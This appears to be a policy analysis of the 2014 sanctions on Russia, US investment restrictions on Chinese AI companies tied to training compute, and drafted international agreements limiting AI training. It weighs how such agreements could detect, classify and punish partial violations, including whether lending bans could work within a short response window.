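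None of this was enough to stop the war. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5 percent that year, but it fell by less than 2 percent, and the economy grew in the next two years. The government shielded its firms on a much larger scale than after 2014. Simola cites Russian finance ministry figures that put its support from 2022 to 2025 at a total of 12 to 13 percent of one year's GDP. Key industries also received subsidized loans.

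### Did the mild steps vaccinate Russia?

On one reading of this history, the 2014 sanctions were strong enough to make Russia build defenses, which were ready by 2022, but too weak to stop it. On the other, the sanctions weakened Russia for eight years at a tolerable cost, while the sanctioning governments kept their strongest measures for a greater offense.

The argument that the 2014 sanctions acted as a vaccine is most convincing for lending. Companies repaid foreign debts because of the ban, and the 2022 version of the ban took nothing more from Russia's largest banks. The argument is less convincing for Russia's other defenses, because Russia built its card system after the full blocking of Bank Rossiya and rushed out of dollars after the full blocking of Rusal. Its strongest defenses may therefore have been a reaction to harsh measures and the threat of more. If so, a harsher start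 in 2014 would have produced them too.

Harsher sanctions in 2014 would have hit Russia when it had no national payment card and its companies owed far more abroad than they did later. The gradual approach mainly helped Russia by giving it time to prepare before the worst measures arrived.

Holding measures back left the West with powerful sanctions to use in 2022, and the freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves shows that eight years of preparation had not made them harmless. But the threat of these measures was also supposed to deter Russia, and its failure to do so weakens the case for holding them back. Russia invaded despite Western leaders' warnings of severe sanctions. It may have doubted the warnings, failed to foresee the freeze on its reserves, or thought Ukraine was worth the sanctions. It is also debatable whether the 2014 sanctions had a low cost, since the EU may have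 lost more money from them than Russia did.

Comparing Sberbank with Alfa-Bank could help to separate the two readings. Alfa-Bank, Russia's largest private bank, was not on the SSI List, and OFAC fully blocked it on the same day as Sberbank. If Sberbank had learned to manage without the West during its years under partial restrictions, its payments business should have suffered less than Alfa-Bank's. The comparison would have to use payments because both banks still had that business in 2022, whereas Sberbank had already lost its long-term Western loans. It would also have to allow for Sberbank's size and state support.

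Such a comparison would show whether partial sanctions made a bank more resilient, but not whether they made Russia more willing to go to war. Historians would need Russian records from before February 2022 to establish that. If Putin's advisers told him that the new reserves and payment systems made the economic cost of an invasion bearable, the vaccine reading would be much stronger. If they expected ruinous sanctions and he invaded anyway, both the preparations and the measures the West had held back mattered less to his decision.

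Even if Russia's defenses reduced the damage in 2022, they were expensive. The government saved oil revenue it could have spent, and companies gave up projects they could not finance. The 2014 sanctions were a mistake on economic grounds only if the harm Russia avoided after 2022 was greater than all it had lost in the eight years before. Nobody has measured both amounts, and the war and the price of oil would make them very difficult to measure.

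## Capital restrictions on Chinese technology companies

Since 2020 the United States has twice limited American investment in Chinese technology companies without freezing the companies' property. One measure bans Americans from trading the shares and bonds of named companies. The other covers private investments, and whether it applies to an AI developer depends partly on how much computing the developer uses to train a model. Chinese companies are harder to pressure this way than the Russian companies sanctioned in 2014, because China's economy is about nine times as large as Russia's was then and its companies can raise far more money at home.

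### A ban on securities already in the market

President Trump signed Executive Order 13959 on 12 November 2020. According to Crowell's *White House Issues Executive Order Prohibiting Investments* (2020), it barred Americans from trading the public securities of "Communist Chinese military companies", or products based on them, from 11 January 2021. K2 Integrity reports that critics found the order unclear and hard to apply. Several companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, challenged their designation in American courts and won.

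President Biden rewrote the ban in Executive Order 14032 on 3 June 2021. Pillsbury's *Biden Admin Updates China Investment Prohibitions, Expands Restricted Chinese Companies* links the change to those court defeats, after which the Treasury took over choosing the targets. The order put 59 companies on the new Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (NS-CMIC) List, including the telecoms company Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the camera maker Hikvision. A company qualifies if it operates, or has operated, in China's defense or surveillance technology sector.

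The ban is almost the opposite of the SSI restrictions, which stopped new long-term loans but let Americans keep trading existing bonds and shares. The ban covers both new and existing securities, but only if they are publicly traded. Under this order, an American bank may make Hikvision a ten-year loan, but an American fund may not buy Hikvision shares, even from another investor.

Americans who already owned the securities had until at least 3 June 2022 to sell them, according to Thompson Hine's *Biden Administration Expands Chinese Military Industrial Company Sanctions* (2021). The designers of the 2014 sanctions had chosen not to force such sales.

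Suppose a Chinese chipmaker has a billion shares worth $10 each, Americans own 100 million of them, and a capital restriction forces them all to sell. The price slides to $9. If the Americans get $9.50 a share on average, they lose $50 million. The chipmaker loses no cash from these sales, because the shares only change hands between investors. But if it issues 50 million new shares while the price is still $9, it raises $450 million instead of $500 million. If Chinese buyers decide the shares are cheap and bid them back up to $10 before it issues new ones, it loses nothing.

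An event study, like those on Russian shares after 2014, could measure the drop to $9 but not whether the company ended up with less money to spend. Huawei has no share price to study, because its employees own it and its shares do not trade.

The AI company SenseTime is a more direct test of whether such restrictions limit funding. OFAC listed it in December 2021, just as it was about to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers. The ban may have lowered the price it got for its shares, but it found other buyers, whereas VTB had no comparable replacement for the bonds it could no longer sell in the West.

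### Investments that depend on training compute

The second measure is the U.S. Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025. It covers American investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. One of its tests for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers usually count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), but the rule also counts operations on whole numbers. The thresholds below come from the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024).

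| Training compute of the Chinese company's AI system | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| 10²³ operations or fewer | Nothing, on this test |
| More than 10²³, up to 10²⁵ | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
| More than 10²⁵ | Not invest |
| More than 10²⁴, if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA | Not invest |

A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold for notice in about seven hours and the threshold for the ban in about 29 days.

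Apart from its compute test, the rule bans investment in a developer of any size that intends its system for military use or mass surveillance. It requires notice of investment in developers of some other systems, such as those meant to control robots. It also bans investments that would otherwise require only notice if the company is on the NS-CMIC List or one of several other American lists.

Investors had asked for a ban threshold of 10²⁶, partly because some widely available commercial models had already reached 10²⁵. The U.S. Treasury chose 10²⁵ after looking at which existing models each threshold would cover. It expected to revise the thresholds as AI developed, but not to apply the changes to investments already made, much as the 2014 directives exempted existing debt.

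The outbound rule mainly covers ownership, and applies to buying a stake, forming a joint venture or setting up a new operation in China. A loan counts only if it gives the lender rights similar to an owner's, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. Americans can therefore make a ten-year loan to a large Chinese AI developer but cannot buy a private stake in it. The 2014 sanctions on Rosneft worked the opposite way, allowing Americans to buy new shares in the company but not to make it a one-year loan.

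American investors can still buy a Chinese technology company's shares on a stock exchange, unless the company is on the NS-CMIC List. The Treasury widened this exception in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Mondaq's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* explains that an American fund may now agree to buy shares before a company goes public, provided the shares are trading by the time the fund receives them. This leaves a large gap in a measure meant to restrict capital, because a company that goes public can receive new money directly from the buyers.

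### How an investor is meant to know

OFAC published the names of the Russian companies. The Treasury refused to publish a list of Chinese companies under the outbound rule, although investors asked for one. It argued that a list would quickly go out of date, miss young companies and encourage the companies on it to reorganize. It also thought that people about to invest in a start-up would know more about the company than the government did.

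The investor therefore has to look into the relevant facts, because the rule applies if it knew them, was aware that they were highly probable, or would have learned them through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury looks at what the investor asked, what assurances it sought in the contract, whether it checked public and private information, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

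An investor can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it is trained on), and then by six. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, published both figures for its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 33 times the threshold for notice and a third of the threshold for a ban. On this test alone, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek but would have had to file a notice.

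The estimate is easy only because DeepSeek published the numbers. A developer that keeps them secret can give an investor a low figure, and the investor may be unable to check it. American banks had the same problem with Rosneft's late payments. A start-up that substantially modifies someone else's model can also count as a developer, so the investor may need to know how a third company trained the original.

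An investor who buys shares in a developer below the threshold does not break the rule if the developer later trains a much larger model. But if an investor bought a convertible note in 2025 and the developer passes 10²⁵ operations in 2026, the rule forbids converting the note into shares, because the conversion counts as a new investment.

### The flat ban proposed in 2026

In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act runs for seven years and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024). It also allows the government to sanction some Chinese companies directly and the Treasury to publish the kind of database it had refused to create.

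On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations under the act. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), they would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the Treasury calls a "super intelligence system". The regulations would also remove the compute thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the pace of the technology, which made it impossible to identify advanced models by a single number.

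The proposal would exempt investments of up to $50,000 and many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026) in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. The old thresholds apply until then.

A flat ban is simpler to enforce because investors no longer have to estimate a developer's training compute, but it removes the only feature of the rule that resembled a graduated response. Under the thresholds, a developer that had trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would lose access to private American investment if its next model used 2 × 10²⁵. The proposal cuts off that access regardless of training compute, so the developer loses nothing more by training the larger model.

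### Compared with the sanctions of 2014

| | Russia in 2014 | Securities ban | Outbound investment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on Western capital | High, because large foreign debts fell due each year | Low, unless the company needs to issue new securities | Probably modest, and greatest for start-ups |
| Substitutes at home | State banks, at the expense of other borrowers | Other buyers of the same securities | Private funds, state money and company profits |
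| Conduct that would end the measure | Complete implementation of Minsk, which Russia could not achieve alone | None specified | Under the thresholds, no longer developing large models; under the proposal, no longer developing AI |
| Allied support | The EU adopted similar limits within weeks | The order binds only Americans | The United States encourages allies to adopt similar rules |

In 2014 Russia owned more abroad than it owed, as China does now, but Russian companies still had trouble when their debts fell due. Money raised by selling shares, however, does not have to be repaid, so a Chinese start-up that loses its American investors faces no pressure until it needs to raise more money.

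Suppose the start-up then wants to raise $1 billion, and Americans would have supplied $200 million of it. If Americans could take part, investors would have valued the company at $10 billion, so the $1 billion would have bought 10 percent of it. Chinese funds supply the whole sum instead, but they value the company at $9 billion and take 11.1 percent. The founders give up another 1.1 percent of the company, but the start-up can buy just as many chips.

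The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the Treasury received about 100 notices of investments in Chinese chips and AI in the rule's first 21 months, or about five a month. That suggests a modest flow of private American money, but the count is a poor measure of how much Chinese companies depend on it. The count leaves out deals the rule prevented, deals investors failed to report and everything bought on a stock exchange. It also doesn't show how many of the companies could have found the money elsewhere.

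Some leading Chinese AI developers could clearly withstand restrictions on foreign capital. DeepSeek built its early models with money from a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba can fund AI research from its e-commerce profits. The restrictions would do more harm to a young company with neither a wealthy parent company nor steady sales.

A Chinese start-up that loses its American investors may miss their help more than their money. The Treasury justified the rule largely by the "intangible benefits" that American investors bring, such as management advice, contacts, access to markets and a better reputation with other investors. A state fund in Shanghai can replace $200 million more easily than it can replace a Silicon Valley investor's contacts. If the Treasury is right, the rule could slow even a start-up with plenty of cash, though the effect would be hard to measure. The 2014 sanctions, by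 contrast, relied on creating a shortage of money.

The securities ban gives its targets little reason to change. A company can be listed if it has ever operated in one of the two sectors, so leaving the sector does not remove the grounds for listing. The White House has also kept renewing the national emergency behind the ban. Xiaomi got off the earlier list by winning in court rather than by changing its business.

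Allied support is weaker than in 2014, when American and European lenders together dominated the supply of foreign capital to Russia. The American order does not stop a fund in London or Singapore from buying the Chinese shares an American fund has to sell. The Group of Seven large democracies endorsed controls on outbound investment in principle in 2023, and at the end of 2024 the European Commission was still considering measures of its own. The COINS Act directs the American government to seek similar rules abroad. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners for them, partly because the Treasury is concerned that its restrictions would hold back American companies but not their foreign rivals.

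China can also retaliate in ways that Russia could not. It supplies rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need and has already restricted their export. Rhodium Group says Beijing is also expanding its own outbound restrictions, which could strain a shaky truce between the two countries.

The United States imposed both investment restrictions because it regarded Chinese progress in these technologies as a threat in itself, not because China had broken an agreement. China had never promised to keep its models below 10²⁵ operations. To get the restrictions lifted, it would have had to give up the technology, not just return to terms it had already accepted.

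The two measures therefore leave the main questions about enforcement unanswered. They do not show whether the threat of losing American investors would keep a developer within a limit its government had agreed to, or whether Beijing would believe a promise to restore investment once the developer complied again. They also do not show whether European governments, which have been slow to join an American campaign against a rival, would act faster against a breach of an agreement they had signed themselves.

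## Partial violations of an agreement to limit AI training

No agreement between countries to limit AI training exists, but researchers have drafted several in enough detail to show what a violation might look like, whether the violator could correct it, and how long the other parties would have to respond.

The drafts mostly work by controlling AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can do 989 trillion calculations a second. A developer trains a model by using these chips to adjust the model's parameters until its answers are good. Some of the drafts set thresholds for training compute, as the American outbound rule does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

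The most advanced models need thousands of advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of these chips, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them. Governments can therefore trace new chips much more easily than software or ideas.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Any serious limit would need the participation of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,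 2026) adds that the White House expected another dialogue by November.

When Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips the same week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

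None of these steps limits training. They resemble the early stages of one possible six-stage path that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes. The first two stages are joint declarations, secure communication channels and exchanges of information. Governments negotiate training limits in the third stage and bring the agreement into force in the fourth.

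### A draft with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They fear that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and they want to stop anyone from building it until developers know how to do so safely. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They would rather limit what models can do than how much computing is used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

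| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 10²², up to 10²⁴ | The developer's government reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a finished model | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the compute level at which the American outbound rule forbids investment in a Chinese developer. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have violated it. A central technical body could authorize exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

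The draft also controls the chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared data center open to inspection. Each party has 120 days to register its chips and must update the register at least every 90 days. It must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and the parties track new chips from the factory. If there is credible evidence of a hidden site, inspectors can demand access within 24 hours.

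A party that suspects a breach first asks the other side to explain. The accused government must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to an Executive Council, which initially consists of only the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI development by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centers.

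The Council has two members and works by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, and apparently also a finding that China had broken the agreement. A party with credible evidence can take Protective Actions alone, without a vote, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Outside emergencies, these actions are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. But between the two main parties, the Council's formal procedure would make mild responses easier to block than violent ones.

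### Breaking a term without leaving

A party partially violates an agreement when it breaks some terms but keeps others and remains in the agreement. Under this draft, for example, a government would do so if it let one company train a model at twice the limit while still registering its chips and admitting inspectors.

A party can end its obligations openly by withdrawing. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, because a country outside the agreement could build a large data center in about that time and the members might need to react. States can disagree about whether a party has left or is cheating. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that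 the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

A secret breakout is an attempt to build the forbidden technology before anyone can stop it. It differs from a partial violation in its aim, which outsiders cannot see. A hidden data center looks much the same in its first month whether its owner wants one better model or a decisive lead over every other country.

Honest errors would be common at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China with no identified owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. A government could easily leave a university's 24 chips off its first register. It might also not know what a company in its territory was doing, although the draft would still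 hold the government responsible.

In a dispute over meaning, both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what the rule means. Suppose a developer performs 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, each taking roughly half as much work as an operation on the usual 16-bit numbers. It might argue that this is equivalent to only 0.8 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations, which is within the limit. Scher and colleagues settled this question in advance by counting whichever figure is higher. They left the exact definition of an AI chip for later, so a party could still claim in good faith that its 500 repurposed gaming processors did not belong on the register.

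A training run at 99 percent of the limit does not violate the agreement, even if the developer chose that figure to avoid a response.

### What treaty law allows

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on broken treaties. The United States never ratified the convention but treats many of its rules as customary law. Article 60 defines a "material breach" as either an unjustified rejection of the whole treaty or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

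If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Disarmament treaties are the usual example.

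The test for material breach is a crude guide to partial violations because it depends on which provision a party broke, not how badly. On a literal reading, a training run 1 percent over the limit could be a material breach, since the limit is essential to the agreement. Filing a register late might be one too, because the draft's preamble says the agreement's stability depends on verification.

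Suspension is also poorly suited to a partial violation. If China trained a model at twice the limit and the United States suspended its own limit in response, both countries would be doing the training that the agreement was meant to prevent. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must also normally notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

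Negotiators could improve on Article 60's default rules by writing a scale of responses into the agreement, because the article leaves in place whatever a treaty provides for breaches.

### Which breaches a violator can put right

A scale of responses would have to account for the size of the breach, the intent behind it, the strength of the evidence and whether the harm is reversible. Sometimes one of these factors will justify a stronger response than another does.

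| Breach | Size and likely intent | Evidence | Can the violator put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party updates its chip register 20 days late | Small, probably careless | Strong, because the filing has a date | Yes, by filing it |
| A party refuses an inspection | Deliberate, but of unknown size | Strong for the refusal, weak for what it may hide | Partly, because a later visit may find an empty building |
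| A party has 1,000 H100s in an undeclared building | Over 60 times the unmonitored limit; could be an oversight or a plan | Weak until inspectors get inside | Yes for the chips, no for any model already trained on them |
| A developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Twice the limit, almost certainly deliberate | Strong in a monitored data center, weak elsewhere | No, because copies of the model may survive |

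A refused inspection is the hardest of these to judge, because the government may be hiding a violation or protecting military secrets at the same site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) mentions two ways to deal with a refusal. The agreement could define it as a violation of procedure, or the other parties could presume that it conceals a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. With the first option, the parties could be certain that a violation had occurred, but their response would presumably be mild. The second justifies a stronger response but could punish a government that was only protecting military secrets.

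The undeclared building matters more than its size suggests. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s running at half their top speed could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just over three weeks. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other forms of enforcement. The other parties might learn of the cluster only after it had produced a model, perhaps from a whistleblower.

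Nobody can reliably take back a trained model, because it is a file of parameters that can be copied. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The violator can delete the file in front of inspectors but cannot prove that no copy remains. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose developers have already published the parameters.

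The other parties could still try to limit how the violator uses the model, because running it for many users takes many chips, and most of those would be in monitored data centers. Scher and colleagues, whose draft focuses on controlling training, warn that controls on use would be more invasive.

A permanent gain can still be small. In recent years, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that pace, doubling the compute gives about the same gain as seven and a half months of ordinary progress in methods. Scher and colleagues also set their limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, so a single run at twice the limit would use up some of that safety margin without necessarily producing a dangerous model. Ten such runs, each somewhat larger than the last, would pose a greater risk.

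### How long the others have

The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the point when the violator's gain can no longer be prevented. It can be very short for a single training run. A developer with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed can go from the limit to twice the limit in less than two and a half days. Even if the other parties detected the violation immediately, the run would be over before the five days allowed for an explanation had passed.

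For a longer secret program, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a model of the window. Two countries have paused the development of more capable AI. The leader is six months ahead. The follower then resumes work in secret, advancing through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, while the leader waits. Four quantities decide whether the leader can respond in time:

- D is the detection delay, from the start of the secret program to its discovery.
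- L is the implementation delay, from discovery until the leader restarts its own program.
- R is the time left in the agreed pause, after which the leader would restart anyway.
- T is the catch-up time, which the follower needs to reach the level where the leader stopped.

The leader keeps its lead at the restart only if it restarts before the follower catches up:

min(D + L, R) < T

The left side is the shorter of the two waits, the one for a response to the violation and the one for the pause to end. When the pause has a long time to run, the condition is simply that D + L is less than T. The response window is then T − D, and the response has to fit inside it. (Gan uses the term slightly differently, for T − L, the time within which the discovery has to come.)

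Suppose the pause lasts 36 months, and the leader needs eight months to discover a secret program and one more month to restart. The catch-up times below are Gan's.

| Month of the pause in which the secret program starts | Catch-up time (T) | Response window (T − D) | Is one month enough to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.0 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 2.3 months | Yes |
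| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.6 months | No |
| 18 | 7.1 months | None | No |
| 24 | 5.7 months | None | No |

The follower is no closer to the leader at month 24 than at the start, because both have kept the pause until then. But both have continued to install chips, for example to serve customers. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a program that starts at month 12 has four times the compute of one that starts at month 0. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research and does not help the follower pick up the leader's ideas any faster, so the catch-up time falls by 28 percent rather than by half.

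A shorter window also makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 points from keeping the pause, 1 point from an open race and 3.2 points from a secret advance if the other country doesn't respond in time. If the chance of timely discovery is 32 percent, a cheater can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points, which is no better than complying. By month 24, inspectors have less than half as long to discover cheating, so they need more than twice as much monitoring to keep the chance at 32 percent. After month 18.9, at the price Gan assumes, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed. Halving the price delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling how fast compute grows brings it forward to month 10.9.

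These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. If both sides keep adding chips during a pause, an inspection system that was fast enough at the start may later be too slow. An agreement that also limited chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, could delay that point.

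The leader's only possible response in the model is to restart, which is close to abandoning the agreement and may not be a credible threat. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join the race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

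### Matching the response to the offense

Recent papers list many responses besides those in the draft. Finke describes sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council as the usual expectation. The more ambitious alternative is for the parties to share the keys to each other's AI chips, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Koopmanschap and Barten find some form of kill switch in four of the eight proposals they compare. A shared key could suit a partial violation well if a party could switch off a few data centers for a month and then switch them back on. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools that are also used for enforcement could be abused. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would bring back the veto problem.

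These papers say very little about which offense should bring which response. Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties and disputes outside their scope. Finke assumes that the parties lack shared keys and that the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. Financial restrictions might fill this gap, depending partly on whether they would work within the response window.

Scher and colleagues come closest to a scale of responses, because they put diplomacy and sanctions before force and require Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate". But they do not say what would be proportionate to a late register or a refused inspection. Under their definitions, any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and that aim permits Protective Actions. A company that trained a model at 1.1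 times the limit would fall into the same legal category as a government racing to build superintelligence. The presumption makes sense if the greatest danger is a breakout that everyone mistakes for a minor offense. A graduated response would need to let a violator rebut the presumption, for example by stopping the run and opening the data center to inspectors.

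## Whether the 2014 design would work against such violations

Scher and colleagues expect the parties to answer an open violation first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Restrictions like those of 2014 could do that job only if six premises hold:

1. The violator needs something that the enforcing governments control.
2. Losing new supplies of it hurts before the violation pays off.
3. The violator's government cannot or will not carry the cost.
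4. The violator believes that the next step will come.
5. The violator believes that relief will follow if it returns to compliance.
6. The enforcers can bear their own losses.

Three hypothetical violators help test this argument. Each uses 10,000 H100 chips for a little under five days to train one model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

- Halden, a private developer in Europe, owes $8 billion in dollar bonds and loans and spends more than it earns.
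- Qinghe, a Chinese company, lives on the profits of its parent's shopping business and on loans from Chinese state banks.
- A defense ministry runs the third project from its own budget, on a military site.

### What AI developers borrow

AI developers depend on lenders far more than they did a few years ago. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade borrowing outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 percent. Amazon issued about $63 billion of bonds in 2026 and Alphabet $45 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026).

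These companies borrow because they are building faster than their income allows. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion in cash in the quarter that ended in September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Without lenders or savings, it would have had to cut that spending by 45 percent.

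Rosneft needed lenders mainly to replace old loans, so it felt the pressure when those loans fell due. A developer that borrows to grow would feel it in the first quarter of sanctions. But Amazon would still own its existing data centers and could keep training models in them.

Smaller companies known as neoclouds, which buy AI chips and rent them out, have fewer financial resources. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that one of them, Nebius, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for a better time to sell bonds. A company that has to find another lender within a year has the weakness that the 2014 directives exploited.

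Lenders may already have shut out some of the weakest borrowers. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes Elon Musk's claim in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. Musk, whose company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, competes with the companies he was describing and probably exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, a lending ban would do little harm to the weakest developers, who can't borrow anyway, and the strongest could survive it. It would do the most harm to those in between, like Halden.

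The best objection is that borrowers find other money. Investors' doubts had pushed the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, another neocloud, as high as 16 percent by early November, according to 东方财富网's *万亿债务撞上高息再融资！AI基建即将面临“利率冲击波”？* (2026). CoreWeave's executives said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at such yields. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that they still expected to pay for most of their building. Loans tied to particular customer contracts would cover 70 to 100 percent of the equipment for those contracts, and customers were due to pay about $9 billion in advance within three months.

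However, the substitution worked because only one source of money had become too expensive. A joint American and Japanese ban would have stopped both JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG, which together arranged one of CoreWeave's recent loans.

The enforcers would still have to draft the ban carefully. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a loan that lets CoreWeave draw $2.6 billion in stages. Under OFAC's 2014 rules, a listed company could keep drawing on a facility it had signed earlier. If the ban worked the same way, a developer planning a violation could arrange a large facility in advance. The enforcers would also have to decide whether advance payments from customers count as debt, since they bring in cash that a company would otherwise have to borrow.

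All this matters very little for Qinghe. The ministry doesn't borrow, and leading Chinese developers can mostly manage without American capital. Some, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, have found other investors by going public.

### A shortage of money against a five-day run

The lending bans of 2014 worked through maturing debt, and not much AI debt matures soon. According to BloombergNEF figures in the 东方财富网 article, only about $13.4 billion of data-center developers' fixed-rate dollar debt falls due in 2027. Refinancing all of it at October 2026 yields would add 2.85 percentage points to the interest rate, or at least $380 million in interest. At least $1 trillion of data-center borrowing comes due within five years, but 65 percent of the neoclouds' debt doesn't mature until 2030 to 2032.

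| Event | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| The invented run, at twice the limit | Under 5 days |
| Deadline for explaining a suspected breach in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 5 days |
| Longest response window in Gan's example of a secret program | 4 months |
| Nebius's short-term loan falls due | 364 days after it began |
| Most neocloud debt falls due | About 3 to 6 years from now |

A run also needs little cash once the chips are in place. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, so five days of electricity would cost about $100,000 at $80 a megawatt-hour. Halden could therefore finish its run even if it were weeks from bankruptcy.

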